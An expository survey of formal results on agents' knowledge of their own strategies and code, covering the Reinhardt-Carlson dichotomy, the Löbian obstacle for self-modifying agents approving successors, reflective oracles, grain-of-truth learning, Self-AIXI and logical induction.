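The absent-minded driver shows why the player has to know how many steps have passed. A driver who knows that his strategy is always to continue still can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. If he remembered continuing once, he would know that he was at the second exit. In Halpern's game, the player forgets an observation, and knowing its strategy is more useful than remembering its move. The player continued whichever move nature made, so it could not learn what nature did by remembering that it continued, but it could by knowing whether it is using *f* or *f*′.

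Maubert and Murano use Puchala's observation to add knowledge of one's own strategy to the uninformed semantics. They include every player's last move in each position of the game and let each player see her own. This works as long as players never change their strategies or what they can observe, but in Maubert and Murano's logic they can change both. A new strategy may come with new observations, as when an agent receives a higher security clearance. Maubert and Murano leave open how far their methods would extend to players who know their own strategies when such changes are allowed.

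A player who has just switched strategies made her earlier moves under the old one, so if she ruled out every history that conflicts with her present strategy, she might rule out the one that happened. To avoid this, she would need to know which strategy she was using at each earlier step.

Giving players more knowledge of strategies can also make a game harder to analyse. Under the informed semantics, no program can decide in general whether a group of players has strategies that together guarantee some goal, where the goal may concern what the players know. This holds even when the players can be ranked so that each one observes at least as much as the one below. Under the uninformed semantics, a program can decide this for players ranked this way. If players also remember their own moves, the ranking requires better-informed players to see every move of those below them.

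### Knowing what others know about one's strategy

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows for cases between the informed and uninformed semantics. In its model, every player knows her own strategy by definition. The modeller then lists what else the players know. For example, Ann might know Bob's strategy, or know that Bob knows Carol's. A strategy is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for every level.

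Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, illustrates the model. The players have to build stacks that start with a card of rank 1, and they can give each other only a few hints. In a simplified example, Ann sees that Bob has a 1 and Carol has a 2. She could tell Bob about his 1, but she would rather use the hint to tell Carol about her 2 and let Bob work out what he has.

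Ann's strategy is to give Carol a hint if Bob has a 1, and otherwise to tell Bob that he doesn't have one. If Bob knows this strategy, he can infer from a hint to Carol that he has a 1, but otherwise he learns nothing about his own cards from it. Knowing her own strategy is therefore not enough for Ann to use it safely, because she can rely on Bob's inference only if she knows that he knows the strategy too.

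Two players may be unable to agree unless a strategy is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. In the consensus problem, Ann and Bob each start with a value and have to agree on one of the two. They count as agreeing only when the chosen value is common knowledge. Suppose one starts with 0 and the other with 1. They first exchange these values over a reliable channel, which makes the values common knowledge. Ann then chooses the smaller value, 0, without announcing it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that her choice is common knowledge if and only if her strategy is.

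If Bob doesn't know Ann's strategy, he considers it possible that she chose 1. If he knows it but Ann doesn't know that he does, she can't be sure that he knows her choice. Likewise, a gap at any higher level of knowledge about the strategy leaves a gap at the same level of knowledge about the choice, so the choice is not common knowledge. If there are no gaps, everyone can work out the choice from the strategy, and everyone knows that everyone can.

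The theorem requires common knowledge only of Ann's strategy, because Bob makes no choice in this example. It also depends on Ann staying silent, because if she announced her choice over the same reliable channel, the two could agree without Bob knowing her strategy.

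## Whether an agent can know both its code and its own reliability

An idealised machine cannot know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true, though it can know either one alone. This result grew out of a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas that the human mind is not a machine. He argued that any consistent machine that can do arithmetic fails to prove some sentence that a person can see is true. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that the person can see this only if she knows which machine it is and that it is consistent. She may therefore be a machine herself, as long as she cannot tell which one. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt turned this reply into a theorem about machines that reason about their own knowledge.

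### The axioms of a knowing machine

The logician Samuel Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short version of the theorem. Imagine asking a machine to list everything it knows in the language of arithmetic, with an extra symbol K for "I know that". K(*A*) is true if the sentence *A* is on the list. A knowing machine satisfies five axioms:

1. It knows every sentence that is true by logic alone.
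2. If it knows "if *A*, then *B*" and knows *A*, it knows *B*.
3. It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
4. It knows that it satisfies axioms 1 to 3.
5. If it knows *A*, then *A* is true.

The last axiom is factivity, which requires every sentence the machine lists to be true. A machine that lists nothing is factive, though it fails axioms 1, 3 and 4. A machine that lists every sentence is not factive, because its list includes "0 = 1". A machine that lists exactly what follows from Peano arithmetic is factive but doesn't know that it is. To know its own factivity, a machine must list "if I know *A*, then *A* is true" for every sentence *A*. To know its code, it must list "I know *A* if and only if *e* outputs *A*" for every *A*, where *e* is one particular program.

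### Deriving the contradiction

Suppose a knowing machine knows both its factivity and its code *e*.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *D* such that Peano arithmetic proves "*D* is true if and only if *e* never outputs *D*".
2. The machine knows that *e* outputs *D* exactly when it knows *D*. So it can infer "*D* is true if and only if I don't know *D*".
3. It can then reason: "Suppose *D* is false. Then I know *D*, and everything I know is true, so *D* is true. That is a contradiction, so *D* is true."
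4. This reasoning uses only things the machine knows, so it knows *D*.
5. Therefore *e* outputs *D*, which makes *D* false. The machine knows a falsehood, contrary to factivity.

Only step 3 requires the machine to *know* that it is factive. A machine that is factive without knowing it gets no further than step 2. An outsider who knows that the machine is factive can complete the argument and conclude that *D* is true and that the machine will never list it. Fenner's machine, which searches for a proof that it runs forever, is in the same position.

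Alexander notes that Reinhardt's version of the theorem did not state this assumption separately. It in effect listed the last two axioms in the opposite order, so the axiom about what the machine knows of itself also covered factivity.

### Knowing that one has some code

A player facing two closed doors can know that some strategy wins without knowing which one. The same distinction applies to a machine's code:

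K(there is a program that outputs exactly what I know)

there is a program such that K(it outputs exactly what I know)

Only the lower statement conflicts with knowing one's own factivity. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could satisfy the upper statement and still know that it is factive, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Carlson's machine avoids the contradiction because *D* has to mention a particular program, and the machine doesn't know which one.

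A machine that knows its own factivity is fairly easy to build if it need not know anything about having a code. The machine lists everything that follows from Peano arithmetic and the five axioms. Factivity is one of those axioms, so it is on the list. We still have to show that everything on the list is true, which looks circular because factivity is that same claim. Alexander, simplifying arguments by Carlson and Stewart Shapiro, first reads K(*A*) as "*A* follows from the axioms, and *A* is true". Under this reading, factivity holds by definition, and the other axioms are easy to check. Since the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true. The words "and *A* is true" are therefore redundant, and K(*A*) means that *A* is on the list.

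Carlson's full result is much harder to prove. The proof relies on sophisticated results about the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond infinity, according to *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013). *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty to the machine's unrestricted knowledge of its own truthfulness, and finds the other half of the dichotomy much easier to prove.

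### Knowing exactly which code

In the other half, the machine knows its exact code but not its factivity. Alexander obtains the code through the recursion theorem:

1. For any program *t*, let *T*(*t*) be a set of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, the axioms of a knowing machine except factivity, and "I know *A* if and only if *t* outputs *A*" for every *A*. It also includes the statements that the machine knows these sentences about *t*.
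2. Given *t*, a program can list everything that follows from *T*(*t*).
3. By the recursion theorem, some program *e* does this with its own text, so *e* outputs exactly what follows from *T*(*e*).
4. Let the machine know exactly what *e* outputs.

The machine knows its code because "I know *A* if and only if *e* outputs *A*" belongs to *T*(*e*), so *e* outputs it. Step 4 makes this sentence true, and the other axioms in *T*(*e*) are also true. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true, so the machine is factive. Although we can prove that the machine is factive, it does not output that conclusion.

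If we add factivity to *T*(*t*), the recursion theorem still supplies a program *e*, but we can no longer show that the axioms are true. To show that factivity is true, we would first have to know that everything that follows from *T*(*e*) is true, and *T*(*e*) now includes factivity. The contradiction derived from *D* shows that no other argument could work. Without factivity as an axiom, *D* is true but the machine never lists it, and no contradiction follows.

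*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) strengthens the construction so that whenever the machine knows *A*, it also knows that it knows *A*. The proof of Löb's theorem then works with "known" in place of "provable". So this machine can know "if I know *A*, then *A* is true" only for sentences *A* that it already knows.

### Why an agent cannot prove its successor safe

An agent that rewrites its own code or replaces itself with another program has to decide whether to trust the result. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. According to the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they called this "tiling" because the agents form a repeating pattern.

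Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can easily prove that the successor will take only *provably* safe actions. To conclude that those actions are safe, it also needs the statement "if this action is provably safe, it is safe". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent rejects a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though an outsider who trusts Peano arithmetic can see that the successor is safe.

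*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents whose later versions may be more intelligent than they are. Such an agent needs some general reason to trust what its later versions will do, because checking every action in advance would defeat the purpose of building a successor to deal with situations the agent can't foresee.

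### How trust limits a line of successors

An agent can trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. For example, an agent whose axioms include the statement that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true can approve a successor that relies on Peano arithmetic alone. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one in the same way. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) shows that, for idealised truthful agents, such a chain of successors must end.

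The proof ranks agents by ordinals. The ordinals start with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by the first infinite ordinal, ω, then ω + 1 and so on. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps. Alexander first assigns ordinals to programs that print programs. A program's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing therefore has rank 0, and one that prints only that program has rank 1. A program that prints programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on forever has rank ω. Some programs have no rank, such as one that prints its own text, because its rank would have to be greater than itself.

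An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program that it knows to have a rank. Suppose a truthful parent creates a child and knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful.

1. The parent can write a program *P* that prints every program the child would list if asked for programs that have ranks.
2. The parent knows the child is truthful, so it knows that all of *P*'s outputs have ranks, and therefore that *P* has one.
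3. The rank of *P* is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of those outputs, which is the child's rank.
4. The parent's rank is greater than that of any program it knows to have a rank, so it is greater than the child's.

The parent only has to write *P*, not run it. If each agent in a line creates the next and knows the next one's code and that it is truthful, each agent ranks below its creator. Ranks cannot fall forever, so the line must end. A truthful agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then have to outrank itself.

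Rank measures only a certain kind of mathematical knowledge, so a child may still be much faster than its parent and better at solving problems. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) points out that a single parent can also create an endless series of improving children, as long as they all rank below the parent. A parent of rank ω, for example, could have children of ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on.

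Two parents can avoid the argument if each writes part of the child's code and keeps that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child although neither knows its full code. But if a single ancestor created both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child still ranks below that ancestor. Agents can still know one another's code under this limit. Alexander reports a construction of infinitely many machines in which each knows the code of all of them, and knows that the machines below it in a suitable ordering are factive.

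### The chocolate example

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the choice of a successor to a simple game. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor those programs accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X can also use a hypothetical device that determines whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence.

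All the candidates below say yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept.

| X accepts Y if and only if | X is a winner | X accepts a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | yes | no |
| Y has the same text as X | yes | yes |
| Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner | yes | no |
| Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | no | yes |
| Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | yes | yes |

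The second program has the same weakness as MIRROR, because it rejects a copy of itself that contains one extra space. The third runs into the Löbian obstacle. If it accepted itself, Peano arithmetic would prove that it is a winner, and hence that it never accepts a program N that always refuses chocolate. But the third program would accept N if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that N is a winner. So Peano arithmetic would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible.

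The fourth program requires only a conditional guarantee, but it accepts every program, including N. For any Y, let *C* be the sentence "if X is a winner, Y is a winner".

1. Suppose *C* is provable. Then X accepts Y.
2. A winner accepts only winners. So if X is a winner, Y is a winner, and *C* is true.
3. Therefore, if *C* is provable, *C* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, *C* is provable, and X accepts Y.

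When Y is N, the sentence *C* is true only because X accepts N and is therefore a loser. DUPOC's cooperation with its copy depends on the same kind of argument, but there the self-fulfilling proof leads to a good result.

In the last program, a "step" is a link in the chain of successors, not a unit of computing time. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X cannot lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step, so X cannot lose in two. Its successors therefore cannot lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on. X accepts a copy of itself because no program loses in fewer steps than itself, and it also accepts every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

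X never has to prove that it is a winner. The programmer carries out the proof above, because it relies on the truth of everything Peano arithmetic proves. X checks only that its successor is no closer to losing than X is. Wei, who corresponded with the post's author, proposed a similar rule, which accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This rule also works, but the author found a program that the "fewer steps" rule accepts and Wei's does not.

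### Acting on what is provable

Programmers can also let an agent act on weaker evidence. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may act once it has proved a sentence *A*. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. The machine can now conclude that *A* is provable but not that *A* is true, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line. A rule like Parikh's, which lets the machine act on "*A* is provable", would make this check unnecessary.

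But the rule doesn't cover everything. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove "for every *n*, *A*(*n*) is provable" without being able to prove "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)". No consistent system that contains Peano arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can always get from the first of these statements to the second. Let *A*(*n*) be "text number *n* is not a proof of 0 = 1". As with the consistency statements Con(*m*), the system can show that *A*(*n*) is provable whether *A*(*n*) is true or false, so it proves "for every *n*, *A*(*n*) is provable". If it could then conclude "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)", it would prove its own consistency.

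Weaver's remedy is to add a symbol for "assertible", where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its consistency is too. The machine may act when it proves that *A* is assertible. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible.

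This approach gives up two familiar principles, that *A* always follows from "*A* is assertible" and that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. It must give up both because of a sentence *L* that amounts to "I am not assertible". The system includes the principle that if a sentence holds, it is assertible. So if *L* held, *L* would be assertible, which contradicts *L*. The system therefore proves that *L* is false. If it could also infer *L* from "*L* is assertible", it would conclude that *L* is not assertible. That conclusion is equivalent to *L*, so the system would prove *L* both true and false.

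### Other ways round the obstacle

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences about what they know or believe. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

A comment on the forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system below it becomes very capable. Such an agent would not have to approve a replacement for its top level, but it also could not improve that level.

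An agent could also give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", which estimates quantities from arguments and may revise its estimates given new ones. If it learns that an argument exists that *X* is large, it could raise its estimate of *X* without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule out this kind of self-trust, because the estimator never treats its conclusions as final. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) likewise studies agents that reason with probabilities, to which the obstacle does not apply.

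### Agents that do not draw every conclusion

A knowing machine accepts every consequence of what it knows, which no real agent does, and Alexander says this assumption is appropriate only for idealised agents. But the contradiction needs very little of this power, since deriving *D* takes only a few inferences, which an ordinary theorem prover could carry out. A real agent can still believe both that *e* is its code and that everything it believes is true, but the theorem shows that a competent reasoner who holds both beliefs is wrong about something. If an agent with these beliefs is right about its code, it must either fail to draw a fairly easy conclusion or end up with a false belief.

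The theorem also assumes that the code alone determines what the machine knows. Alexander gets the list of what it knows by letting it work without outside disturbance. The beliefs of a robot that learns from a camera depend on what it sees as well as on its program, so the robot can know its whole program without being able to say that the program outputs exactly what the robot knows.

Real agents also work with proofs of limited length. For any fixed limit *k*, Peano arithmetic does prove "if this action has a safety proof of at most *k* symbols, it is safe". An agent can therefore trust a successor that stops searching at *k* symbols, if the proof of this sentence is short enough for the agent to find. For some claims, that proof is nearly *k* symbols long. If the limit grows fast enough, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem allows one short proof that covers every limit only when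 the system can already prove all the safety claims above some threshold.

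## Whether randomness and approximation make self-prediction consistent

A prediction of a definite outcome can be wrong because someone acts on it. For example, a diner might hear which of two wines she is predicted to order, then order the other. A prediction that gives only probabilities, or that allows for a small error, can be right even about an agent that acts against it.

### Why two programs cannot both predict each other

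In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose the players are programs that never randomise and have each other's source code, which the recursion theorem makes possible. Suppose also that each correctly predicts the other's move and makes the best reply.

1. Since the programs never randomise, the first shows a definite side. Say it is heads.
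2. The second predicts heads and shows tails.
3. The first predicts tails and shows tails to match it.
4. This contradicts step 1. Starting with tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

So at least one program fails to predict the other. If both try to predict by running the other's code, neither ever moves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who argued in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help either, because players that consult it are no longer ordinary programs.

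Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. If each shows heads with probability 1/2, each can know the other's odds and still have no better reply. But this doesn't explain how a program that calculates its best reply would arrive at those odds, because heads, tails and every mixture of the two are equally good against an opponent who plays them.

### A device that may answer at random

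Fallenstein and colleagues give programs access to a device called a reflective oracle. A program can toss coins, and it can also send the oracle a question consisting of a program *M* and a number *p* between 0 and 1. *M* may consult the same oracle. The question is whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and the oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers 1.
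- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Each answer is a separate random event, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

Suppose a program *M* obtains its own text, asks the oracle whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *r*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* were greater than 1/2, *M* would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, and *r* would be 0. If *r* were less than 1/2, *M* would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and *r* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *r* is exactly 1/2 and *M* outputs 1 half the time.

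*M* can find out these odds by first asking the same question with other values of *p*. The answer is always 1 with *p* = 0.49 and always 0 with *p* = 0.51. But *M* can't find out what it will output this time, because its output depends on an answer it has not yet received, and asking early only produces another random answer. Programs that act against predictions, as *M* does, can therefore know only their odds. But if a program consults the oracle about itself and then outputs 1 whatever the answer, it can learn its output in advance with certainty.

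### Why such an oracle exists

The rules have to hold for all programs at once, including programs that ask about programs that ask about them, so it isn't obvious that any oracle can follow them. The contrary program shows how the proof works. For each value of *r*, the rules permit certain answers:

| Value of *r* | Probability that *M* outputs 1 | Permitted probability of answering 1 |
|---|---|---|
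| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | 0 |

The oracle is consistent about *M* if *r* is one of the values permitted at *r*. Plotted against *r*, the permitted values run along the top of the graph, drop vertically at 1/2 and continue along the bottom. This line has no gaps, so it must cross the diagonal, where the permitted value equals *r*. Without randomisation, the vertical part would be missing and the line would jump over the diagonal.

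The full proof uses an infinite list that contains, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. Each list permits certain new lists, in which the new answer probabilities must follow the three rules, given the old output probabilities. A program's new output probability comes from looking one step ahead. If the program begins by tossing a coin, it is the average of the old output probabilities for the two ways of continuing. If the program begins by consulting the oracle, the average is weighted by the old probabilities of the two answers.

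A generalisation of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one list is among the lists that it permits. The answers in that list agree with what the programs do, so the list describes a reflective oracle. The proof shows that an oracle exists but gives no method for finding one.

### Players who maximise expected payoff

Take an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let *E* be a program that simulates the result of each action and then outputs 1 with probability

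(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2

*E* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and takes the action that matches the answer. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If payoffs are scaled so that $20 counts as 1 and $15 as 0.75, *E* outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle therefore answers 0, and the agent takes the $20.

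A spurious proof can mislead a program in the five-and-ten problem but not this agent, because the designer supplies a model of what each action would lead to, including the action the agent doesn't take. The method therefore assumes an answer to the hard question in that problem.

In a game, the simulation includes the other players. It still finishes, because each simulated player consults the oracle once and moves. For matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads. Heads is worth *b* to the first player and tails is worth 1 − *b*, so its program *E* outputs 1 with probability *b*. For the second player, who wins when the coins differ, the probability is 1 − *a*. The oracle's rules then require the following:

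- The first player always shows heads if *b* is above 1/2, and always tails if *b* is below 1/2.
- The second player always shows tails if *a* is above 1/2, and always heads if *a* is below 1/2.

If *b* were above 1/2, *a* would be 1, and then *b* would be 0, a contradiction. Every other case except *a* = *b* = 1/2 fails in the same way. All the randomness in the players' moves comes from the oracle's answers.

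Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players are in Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. The same calculation for two other games gives these results, where 1 stands for always showing heads or always cooperating:

| Game | Possible values of (*a*, *b*) |
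|---|---|
| Matching pennies | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Both players win if the coins match | (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 1) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (0, 0) |

In the second game, some oracles make the players match every time and others make them match only half the time. The rules don't favour either kind, so the theory doesn't determine how well the players do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent defects even against an exact copy of itself that it can predict perfectly. It compares its two actions while holding the copy's probability of cooperating fixed, and defecting always earns more in that comparison. DUPOC, which cooperates with its copy, does not choose this way.

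### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

These players know one another's programs, but a player usually has to learn about its opponents from their moves. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. Each player's beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

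This last condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best replies to their beliefs. The set of strategies the players consider possible must include the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. This is no longer true if we add the strategy that copies the opponent's last move.

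A diagonal argument rules out the natural choice, the set of all computable strategies. For any program that predicts moves, another program can run the predictor and make the move to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. So no program can learn to predict every computable strategy, and a player whose beliefs cover all of them generally isn't computable and therefore lies outside the set.

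Leike and colleagues use the larger set of strategies that programs can compute with one shared reflective oracle. Some of these programs may run forever without choosing a move, and the oracle has to turn them into proper strategies. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts, the oracle treats its probability of outputting 1 as some number between 0.3 and 0.5. A player can find this number without running the program by asking the oracle whether the number is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten questions determine it to within about a thousandth.

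The set must also contain a strategy that represents a player's beliefs about all the others in the set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds such a strategy using the recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own text. The program takes a weighted average of all the strategies, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. It needs its own earlier predictions to calculate the weights, so it asks the oracle about its own text. The best reply to these beliefs is also in the set because, as before, a player can compare two actions with one question to the oracle.

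Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that players with such beliefs eventually play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium of a known repeated game. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove this result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. They supply the proof and also allow more than two actions.

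When players don't know which game they are playing, a grain of truth isn't enough for them to learn to play best replies. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the time respectively. Both could do better by changing their routines, but each believes that any change will probably lead to payoffs of zero forever, so neither does. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for it for a while, and then picks again. The probability that each player using this method is within any given margin of its best reply approaches 1 over time.

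Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich set of strategies could contain a grain of truth. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's version changes each payoff by a tiny random amount. In matching pennies, exact ties between heads and tails then almost never occur, so players who maximise their payoffs stop randomising and become predictable. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their players consider only a countable list of possibilities, which excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also assign odds to programs that never halt so that both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. This answers the theorem, but the players' randomness then depends on exact ties, which an approximation to the oracle may not preserve.

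### An agent that predicts its own later moves

A player can also be uncertain about its own strategy. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans by searching through all possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this search with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, assigns probabilities to the strategies it might be following and updates them as it observes its own moves. At each step, it works out how good each action would be if its later moves went as predicted, and takes the best one. It needs probabilities only for later moves, which even Levi allows, and not for the move it is choosing.

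Suppose the agent repeatedly faces a choice between taking 5 points and going on to a second choice between 10 points and 0. If it thinks it would take the 10 with probability 0.9, it expects 9 points from going on, so it does. If it thinks the probability is 0.4, it expects only 4 points from going on, so it takes the 5. It then never reaches the second choice, where it would certainly take the 10, so it may never correct its estimate. It correctly predicts every move it actually makes, but gets 5 points each time when it could get 10.

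Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, under a condition that excludes cases like this one. The condition is that the agent's shortfall after actions it avoids can't exceed its shortfall after actions it takes by too much. They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) restates Self-AIXI's objective with an added penalty for inaccurate self-prediction, and also notes that the agent must explore enough. In small tests by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

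The proof also assumes that the strategies Self-AIXI considers include the one it follows, which gives it a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues left open which sets of strategies meet this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle meet it, though they don't settle the condition about avoided actions. They also correct a formula in the earlier paper that omits what an action would reveal about the agent. In their version, the agent treats each action it considers as evidence about its own strategy, and hence about its later moves.

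### Learning about others from oneself

If an agent's action is evidence about its strategy, it may also be evidence about the strategies of similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. An agent that gives more weight to simpler universes therefore starts with some expectation that others will behave as it does.

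These agents choose the action that would be the best news about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, and suppose an agent gives probability *s* to its opponent making the same move as it does. Then

value of cooperating = 2*s*

value of defecting = *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*

so it cooperates if *s* is above 3/4. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy has *s* = 1 and cooperates, whereas the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect. Both kinds can predict themselves and each other. They act differently because only one kind treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's.

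Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, come close to a state in which each makes the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can still be wrong about moves nobody makes. For example, two copies could both keep defecting because each wrongly believes that, even if it cooperated, the other would defect.

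### Finding an oracle by trial and error

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, the contrary program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1, without consulting the oracle, and do the opposite of the more likely answer. The contrary program would then always produce the same output, so the oracle would have to predict that output with certainty, but its more likely answer would be wrong.

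Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions in order. At stage *k* it assigns the first *k* questions answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*k*. It then runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether any result breaks the rules. If no refinement of the current assignment passes the next check, it goes back and tries a different assignment.

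Suppose the contrary program takes four steps. Up to stage 3 it hasn't finished, so any answer about it passes, and the procedure might choose 0. At stage 4, only 1/2 passes. The procedure may now change an earlier probability by at most 1/16, so it has to go back and replace the 0. Each stage has finitely many possible assignments, so every answer is revised only finitely often. But there is no way to tell when the last revision has happened, so a player who has to move by a deadline can use only the current guess.

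A reflective oracle's random answers also give less information than its definition might suggest, too little to solve the halting problem. Some reflective oracles aren't limit-computable.

The players also have to share an oracle. In the game where both win by matching, one oracle might lead players to choose heads and another might lead them to choose tails. If each player consulted a different one, both would predict a match but they would always choose differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for all players. They find the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

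### Being almost right about one's own beliefs

A program without an oracle can still have accurate beliefs about itself if small errors don't matter. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes programs, called logical inductors, that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them as they find more proofs. Roughly, no efficiently computable strategy for betting against these probabilities can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable, though extremely slow.

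Suppose the program assigns a probability each day to the sentence "today the program gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". A bettor could profit if the program kept answering 0.3, because the sentence would be true every day, or 0.7, because it would be false every day. The probability therefore approaches 0.5 as the days pass. The program can predict that its probability is close to 0.5, but not which side of 0.5 it is on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) concludes that logical inductors can have accurate beliefs about their current beliefs without paradox.

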